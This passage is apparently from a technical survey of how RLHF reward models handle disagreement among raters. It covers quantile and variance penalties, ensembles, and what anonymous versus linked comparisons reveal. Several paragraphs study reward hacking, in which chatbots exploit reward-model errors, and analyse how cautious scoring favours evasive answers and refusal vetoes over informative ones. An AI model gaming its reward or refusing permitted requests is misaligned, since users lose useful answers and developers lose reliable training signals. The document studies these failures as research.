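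Collecting several ratings for every candidate is impractical for a deployed chatbot, so Zou and colleagues instead reworded each response slightly and measured how much a reward model's score changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after adjusting for length and average reward. This method can find contested prompts, but because it measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, it will also flag responses that people agree on when the model's scores for them are unstable.

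Optimizing a chatbot against a predicted distribution is a harder test than choosing among a few candidate responses, because the chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the mean or the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared several reward models for this kind of training in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Reward hacking soon lowered response quality with both a plain mean-and-variance model and a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. Quality did not fall in this way when they added "anchor" labels stating whether each response exceeded a low and a high standard. These labels help to determine the mean and variance, which comparisons alone do not. When they used the anchored model to choose among finished responses, scoring by lower quantiles gave better results.

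The anchor labels came from a stronger reward model or an AI judge, so the improvement may come as much from that extra supervision as from modelling disagreement. Fang and colleagues also measured quality with another reward model. Their results concern hacking relative to one true reward and can't show how different raters fared.

### Whom a low quantile protects

Scoring responses by a low quantile seems to protect the least satisfied raters, but it only changes which raters can lose. If a response scores s at the 0.01 quantile and the distribution is accurate, at least 99% of raters value it at s or more. A quantile is still a single number for each response, though, so the theorem about hackable pairs applies to it too. When raters rank policies differently, the score remains hackable for some of them.

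In the medical example, suppose 98% of raters value the direct answer, A, at 1 and the answer with warnings, B, at 0.4, while the other 2% value A at 0 and B at 1. The 0.01 quantile is then 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so optimizing it moves the policy from A to B, and each rater in the majority loses 0.6. At the 0.05 quantile, A scores 1 and B still scores 0.4, so A wins. A lower quantile therefore allows a smaller group to veto a response.

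The 2% can veto an answer just as easily if they misread it or want to sabotage it. Borda count tightly limits the influence of one rater in 100, but at the 0.01 quantile that rater can determine the whole score.

Caution also favours bland answers. If 97% of people value an informative answer at 0.9 and 3% value it at 0.2, it loses at the 0.01 quantile to an evasive answer that everybody values at 0.3. The jailbreak experiment couldn't reveal this drawback, since the safe response was always the right one. Its accuracy figures come mostly from ordinary requests, so they are weak evidence about contested questions that deserve an answer. Some developers may still want to let a single objection veto an answer in particular areas. Zhang and colleagues mention the policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe, which a developer can at least state and defend.

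The mean-and-variance version also penalises enthusiasm as much as dislike. In the college example, the Pell Grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so a normal distribution puts the 0.01 quantile at about −9, even though no student values it below −1. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the students who gain 10 stretch its lower tail as much as its upper one.

Even when the distribution is exact, choosing by a low quantile can protect the wrong people, because the result depends on each person's zero point, as it does under the worst-off rule. If zero means not hearing about the grant, mentioning it scores −1 at the 0.01 quantile, so the chatbot leaves it out. If zero for low-income students means hearing about the grant, leaving it out scores −10, so the chatbot mentions it.

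The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. The unhappy 1% can be different people for each prompt, which most people would accept, or the same people every time. A distribution that doesn't identify individuals can't distinguish these cases.

A milder penalty reduces these drawbacks but may achieve little. When choosing the best of several responses, Wang and colleagues found that scoring by μ − 0.4σ gained only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points over scoring by the mean alone. The benchmarks measured whether the choice was correct by a common standard, so these gains aren't evidence that dissenting raters were better off.

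### Disagreement and scarce data

A reward model can also be uncertain because it has seen too few comparisons of a certain kind, which is a different problem from disagreement among raters. If 10,000 raters split evenly over a joke, the developer knows almost exactly how divided people are. But when nobody has rated anything like a new response, the model can't reliably predict how people would rate it, even if they would all agree.

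Reward-model ensembles are meant to detect this lack of knowledge. The developer trains several reward models on the same data from different random starting points and checks where their scores differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task, using five random seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning. On helpfulness and summarization data similar to their training data, the models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

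Eisenstein and colleagues tried conservative ways of combining five reward models, such as subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the mean, to discourage a policy from exploiting one model's errors. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and worked better when the members had different pretraining. Taking the lowest score worked less well than the alternatives. Hacking persisted where all the members made the same mistake. For example, chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. A distributional model likewise can't reveal a bias that the raters share, because the bias produces no disagreement in their ratings.

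The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) brings the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules for ensembles under one framework, in which the reward model outputs a distribution, and recommends a lower effective reward when the model is uncertain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the width of its distribution as a measure of the model's confidence, but also says that the distribution can capture disagreement between annotators. A developer can't tell from a single width whether it reflects the model's confidence or the annotators' disagreement.

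Zou and colleagues derive a penalty for uncertainty about the average rating that shrinks as ratings accumulate. It is proportional to σ/√n, where n is the number of ratings, so raising n from 4 to 100 divides it by five. The penalty for disagreement in their entropic rule, however, doesn't depend on n. For normally distributed ratings it is βσ²/2, or 0.5 when β and σ are both 1.

Some methods measure uncertainty and disagreement separately. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures uncertainty from an ensemble and disagreement from the variance of annotators' ratings, and discounts the reward for both. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated control tasks with synthetic annotators. Singha assumes that the reward is less trustworthy where annotators disagree. This is sensible if they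 are making mistakes, but if they want different things, the average rating may be accurate but unwelcome to some of them.

For language models, a developer could train an ensemble of distributional models, each of which predicts a mean and a spread of rewards for a response. The average of the predicted spreads estimates how much people disagree, and the variation between the predicted means estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. If the means vary, the developer should collect more comparisons of similar responses. If the models predict similar means and a large spread, more data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement. The developer then has to find the missing context, give different people different responses, or decide which people will get a response they like less.

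## What anonymous comparisons can reveal about individual raters

To decide which people will get a response they like less, a developer has to know which preferences each person holds across many responses. A typical entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a choice, but doesn't show which other choices the same person made. More entries of this kind give a more precise estimate of the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair, but they don't show which preferences occur together in one person.

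### Averages that the votes leave open

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always show which of two responses has the higher average utility. Their proof uses two possible populations, each split evenly into two groups. Everyone values response a at 0, but the groups value response b differently.

| | Value of b to half the raters | Value of b to the other half | Average value of b |
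|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Response b has the higher average in Population 1 and response a has it in Population 2, but the vote splits evenly in both. A method that always draws the same conclusion from the same data will therefore rank the responses wrongly for at least one population.

These raters always choose the response they value more. Real raters waver when they care little, which might seem to give the method something to work with. Shirali and colleagues show that it isn't enough. They extend the result to every model in which the chance of a choice changes continuously with the difference in reward, including the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 32.4% of raters value b at 4 units more than a, and the rest value a at 1 unit more than b. Response b then wins

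0.324 × 0.982 + 0.676 × 0.269 = 50%

of comparisons, and its average value is 0.62 higher. If we swap a and b throughout, the vote is still even, but a now has the higher average. The unavoidable loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues calculate comes from the same ambiguity.

### Many populations with the same votes

Anonymous votes reveal even less about the people behind them than about the average. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much a forced choice between two responses leaves open. They describe a population by three numbers:

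- m is the share of votes for the first response minus the share for the second.
- v measures lasting disagreement. Each rater has a personal average answer, counting +1 for the first response and −1 for the second, and v is the variance of these averages across raters.
- t is the share of answers that would have been ties or abstentions if the form had allowed them. Raters settle these by a fair coin flip when they have to choose.

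Unlimited anonymous votes determine m. The other two can take any values of zero or more that satisfy

t ≤ 1 − |m| and v ≤ 1 − t − m².

In the college example, 80% of votes go against the Pell Grant information, so the magnitude of m is 0.6. If there are no hidden ties, v can range from 0, when every student votes for the information 20% of the time, to 0.64, when a fifth of students always vote for it and the rest never do. But t can also be as high as 0.4. In that case, 60% of students prefer something else and 40% are indifferent, and all the votes for the information come from the half of the indifferent students who happen to pick it.

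Letting raters abstain reveals t directly. Asking the same question twice reveals v, because two different raters disagree more often than one rater changes their answer, and the difference between these rates is exactly v/2. The difference is 32 percentage points if a fifth of students always want the grant information and the rest never do, 12 points if 40% are indifferent and the rest never want it, and zero if all students are identical. This makes the repeat test described earlier precise, provided that raters don't just remember their first answer.

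Measuring v and t separately for every pair would take a lot of data. To determine with 95% confidence whether each is above some threshold on one question, when the true values are at least 0.1 away from that threshold, the guarantee from Saravanan and colleagues requires about 61,000 ordinary votes, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 votes with an option to abstain. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 of each other kind were enough, but usually only a handful of raters see a pair. Estimates pooled over many similar questions are more realistic.

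With three or more responses, it can also be impossible to tell from the votes which rankings individual raters hold, even if every rater is consistent and there are no ties. Suppose a chatbot can open a speech with a joke, an anecdote or a quotation, and the raters are split evenly between the two rankings below.

| | Half the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | joke, anecdote, quotation | quotation, anecdote, joke |
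| Population 2 | anecdote, joke, quotation | quotation, joke, anecdote |

Raters split evenly on every pair in both populations. But in Population 1 the anecdote is everyone's second choice, while in Population 2 half the raters rank it first and half rank it last. A developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their last choice should use the anecdote in Population 1 and the joke in Population 2, but can't tell from the votes which population is the real one.

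Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of populations like this to show which voting rules a developer can apply to anonymous comparisons. Among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, only Borda count and its equivalents depend on the pairwise shares alone. Counting first choices, for example, requires more information. The developer can also use some rules of other kinds, such as Copeland's, which counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority.

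Asking raters to rank all three openings would immediately distinguish the two populations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who conclude that binary choices are sometimes not enough to separate groups with different preferences and recommend ternary or other richer feedback.

### A distribution for each response is not a distribution over raters

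The distributional preference models in the previous section predict how much the value of each response varies. Even with a perfect prediction, we can't tell who gains and who loses when one response replaces another. Suppose a developer replaces response a, which is worth 0 to half the raters and 1 to the other half, with response b, which is worth 0.1 to half and 1.1 to the other half.

| How the values line up | Raters worse off | Loss to each of them |
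|---|---|---|
| Raters who value a at 1 value b at 1.1 | 0% | – |
| A rater's value for a says nothing about their value for b | 25% | 0.9 |
| Raters who value a at 1 value b at 0.1 | 50% | 0.9 |

Every row has the same two distributions and the same average gain of 0.1. The first row is plausible if b only corrects a typo in a, and the last row is plausible if a and b take opposite sides of an argument.

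The original distributional models assume the case in the middle row, because their formula draws the values of a and b independently. Given these two distributions, the categorical version would predict that 25% of raters prefer a, whatever the true percentage is. If every rater in the training data preferred b, the model could fit this only by moving the two distributions further apart than they really are. The correlation that Zhang and colleagues added to the formula helps with this problem for a single pair.

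When raters have compared a with b directly, the developer doesn't need the distributions to find the share who would be worse off with b. Apart from mistakes and random choices, it is the share who chose a. But a new policy changes the responses to many prompts, and the shares for separate prompts don't determine what share of people would be worse off overall.

Suppose training changes the responses to three prompts, 60% of raters prefer the new response on each prompt, and every change matters equally to everyone. A rater is worse off overall if they dislike at least two of the three changes. If the same 40% dislike all three, 40% are worse off. If 10% dislike all three and everyone else dislikes exactly one, only 10% are worse off. If 60% dislike two changes and the remaining 40% like all three, 60% are worse off, even though a majority approved of every change. To distinguish these cases,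 the developer has to compare the same rater's preferences across prompts.

### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

The distributions are also hard to recover from comparisons. In the mean-and-variance model, each predicted choice depends only on the gap between the two means divided by the square root of the summed variances. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation doubles both parts of that fraction, so the predictions stay the same. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged. A Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance, so only the added constant remains ambiguous.

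The ambiguity of scale doesn't matter if the developer only ranks responses to one prompt. Doubling the scale doubles even a low quantile such as μ − 2.33σ for every response, so the ranking stays the same. The ambiguity matters more for finding the most divisive prompts. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons would allow a different scale for each prompt, and only the network's shared parameters link the scales. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

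Fang and colleagues remove both ambiguities with two anchor labels per response, which record whether its utility reaches a low threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution function Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + σz₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% put another response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

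The solution assumes a normal distribution, which can't represent two separate camps, and it assumes that all raters understand the thresholds in the same way. Fang and colleagues avoided the second assumption by taking the labels from a single reward model or AI judge and placing the thresholds at fixed quantiles of its scores. Such labels can fix the scale, but they contain no direct information about how much people disagree. In the experiments, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them.

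Anchor labels from a large sample of people could measure disagreement about each response, but they wouldn't show who is worse off when b replaces a in the earlier example. In all three rows of the table, half of the raters would put each response above a threshold of 0.5, and anonymous labels don't show whether the same raters do so for both.

### Ensembles that vote like the population

A developer could instead give up on recovering the real raters and look for any set of rewards that would vote as they do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose this for datasets without rater identities. They use an ensemble of k reward functions, r₁ to r_k, with weights w₁ to w_k that sum to 1. The ensemble's vote for response y over response y′ is

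p̂(y, y′) = the sum of the weights of all the rewards with r_j(y) > r_j(y′).

Let p(y, y′) be the share of raters who prefer response y to response y′, and let p̂(y, y′) be the ensemble's estimate of that share. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and p averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses from a base policy. At ε = 0.01, a typical error is about 10 percentage points.

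The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward. The system can show the user answers from several policies, choose the policy that suits the user, or pick one at random according to the weights. A response that a quarter of raters prefer can then appear, whereas a single strongly optimized policy would almost never produce it.

An exactly calibrated ensemble always exists, and for one prompt with m possible responses, it needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rewards. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every share exactly. An algorithm that could do it efficiently could also determine whether any population could have produced a given table of shares. Some tables are impossible, such as one in which everybody prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and recognizing them is NP-hard when there are many responses.

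Approximate calibration takes far fewer rewards. If we pick k raters at random and weight their rewards equally, then for a pair on which a share p of the population prefers the first response, the share among the k raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error is therefore at most ε when k is at least 1/(4ε), and some choice of k raters must do at least as well as the average. For ε = 0.01, 25 rewards are enough, however many people and responses there are. This proves that a small ensemble exists, but it doesn't give the developer a way to find one, because nobody can observe the raters' complete rewards.

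In practice, the researchers add one reward model at a time. Each new model learns to predict the current ensemble's remaining error, and the method then readjusts all the weights. They trained ensembles of eight models on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average share choosing the majority's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
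| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four rewards had a lower squared error on new prompts than the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off at around six. The members of an ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another. The "raters" in PersonalLLM are scores from models, so only three of the datasets record human judgments.

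Beating a single reward is easier than it sounds, because a single reward in this test always predicts that 100% of raters will choose the same response, so it does badly whenever raters are split. An ensemble of one reward and its exact opposite, weighted equally, predicts an even split on every pair, and it still beats the best single reward on any pair where the majority is smaller than 75%. A better test would compare the ensemble's predictions with the probabilities from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

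### Calibrated votes from rewards that nobody holds

An ensemble can also match every vote exactly without containing any real person's reward. Suppose the real raters are Population 1 in the speech-opening example. An ensemble with Population 2's two rankings is perfectly calibrated to them, although no rater has either ranking. A developer who used it to protect the worst-off rater would choose the joke, which half of the real raters like least. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any ensemble that reproduces the votes. They also note that pairwise data can't guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more responses.

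A developer may also worry that some members of the ensemble represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a reward disagrees with a randomly chosen rater. They call a reward an outlier if this rate is more than

β × (the lowest rate any reward can achieve) + (β + 1)√ε,

where the developer picks a β of at least 2. In an ε-calibrated ensemble, outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). Removing them leaves an ensemble whose average squared error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

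This guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. On MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters chose the majority's option, so every reward disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. At β = 3, the threshold is above 100%, so nothing counts as an outlier. At smaller values of β, the theorem allows outliers to make up more than half of the ensemble.

When the threshold does exclude a reward, that reward may belong to the minority that the ensemble was supposed to represent. In the college example, the low-income students' reward disagrees with a random rater 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the high-income students' reward. For an exactly calibrated ensemble and β = 3, the threshold is 60%, so pruning would remove the low-income students' reward. Adding questions on which all the students agree wouldn't change this, because it would lower that reward's disagreement rate and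 the threshold in the same proportion.

### Comparisons linked to the same rater

Much of this ambiguity disappears if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. A random identifier for each person is enough, so the developer doesn't need names.

Shirali and colleagues show what just two linked comparisons per rater can add. They train a model on such pairs to predict how likely one person is to make two given choices. The two comparisons can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The developer then asks the model about a single comparison repeated. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a rater picks y both times over y′, and J₂ the chance that the rater picks y and then y′. Then

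J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² = the variance, across raters, of the chance of picking y.

Suppose half the raters pick y 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. J₁ is 0.41 and J₂ is 0.09, so the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If every rater instead picks y half the time, J₁ and J₂ are both 0.25 and the variance is zero. Anonymous votes would split 50–50 in both cases.

Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of how much the raters' reward gaps vary. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct direct preference optimization. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary training favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. The estimate is rough when people disagree strongly. In the 90–10 case it gives a variance of 2.6, but the true gaps of +2.2 and −2.2 have a variance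 of 4.8.

Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose one person of every type labels each pair, and all of them follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each type's odds of choosing y over y′ are e raised to that type's reward gap. Multiplying the odds adds the gaps, so

(chance that all types choose y) / (chance that all choose y′) = e^(sum of the types' reward gaps).

Unanimous votes therefore reveal the average gap. If two types have gaps of +3 and −1, both choose y 25.6% of the time and both choose y′ 3.5% of the time. The ratio is about 7.4, or e², so the gaps sum to 2 and their average is 1.

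The method discards the other 71% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly on the labels and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of pairs, versus 89.6% for ordinary training. But the researchers resampled the three types' choices until they agreed, which a developer can't do with real people.

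As a more practical alternative, they suggest learning a separate reward for each type and then averaging the rewards. This uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

With a separate reward for each rater, we can also count how many raters a change of policy makes worse off. A rater's comparisons don't determine the zero point of that rater's reward, and its unit depends on an assumption about noise. Neither affects whether the rater gains or loses, because a fall in expected reward is still a fall after we add 10 to every value or double them all. So we can count the losers without the common scale that averaging requires, though we need enough comparisons from each rater to cover the responses that the change affects.

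### Raters who misreport

All of this assumes that raters answer honestly, but Borda count gives them a reason not to. In the medical example, two raters could make their favourite answer win by ranking a refusal above an answer they preferred to it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether another method could remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy that scores higher on their own reward by answering as if they had a different reward.

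Some methods designed for diverse raters, including MaxMin-RLHF, fail this test. A single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under one method that maximizes a cautious estimate of average utility. In one example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the features that do matter.

Strategyproofness also limits the utility a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 2.5% with 40 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The fixed voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two fixed options may be worthless to everyone.

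They avoid this result by assuming that rewards are linear in known features and that the available policies can vary the average amount of each feature independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the mean is 4. If the last rater claims 1,000 instead, the median is still 3, but the mean rises to 202. Errors in the estimates leave raters some incentive to misreport, but this incentive shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons that cover the features well.

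The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how strongly the people on either side of it feel. In the college example, the median student would lose 1 unit from hearing about the Pell Grant, so the method would leave the information out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their policy approaches the highest average utility as raters and comparisons increase, but such a guarantee can't hold for a population as lopsided as this one.

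Paid contractors who never use the finished model have little reason to misreport, while people who rate a chatbot they rely on have more. The median rule can protect against misreporting only if the developer keeps each rater's comparisons separate, because in anonymous data one person who submits a thousand comparisons looks the same as a thousand people who agree.
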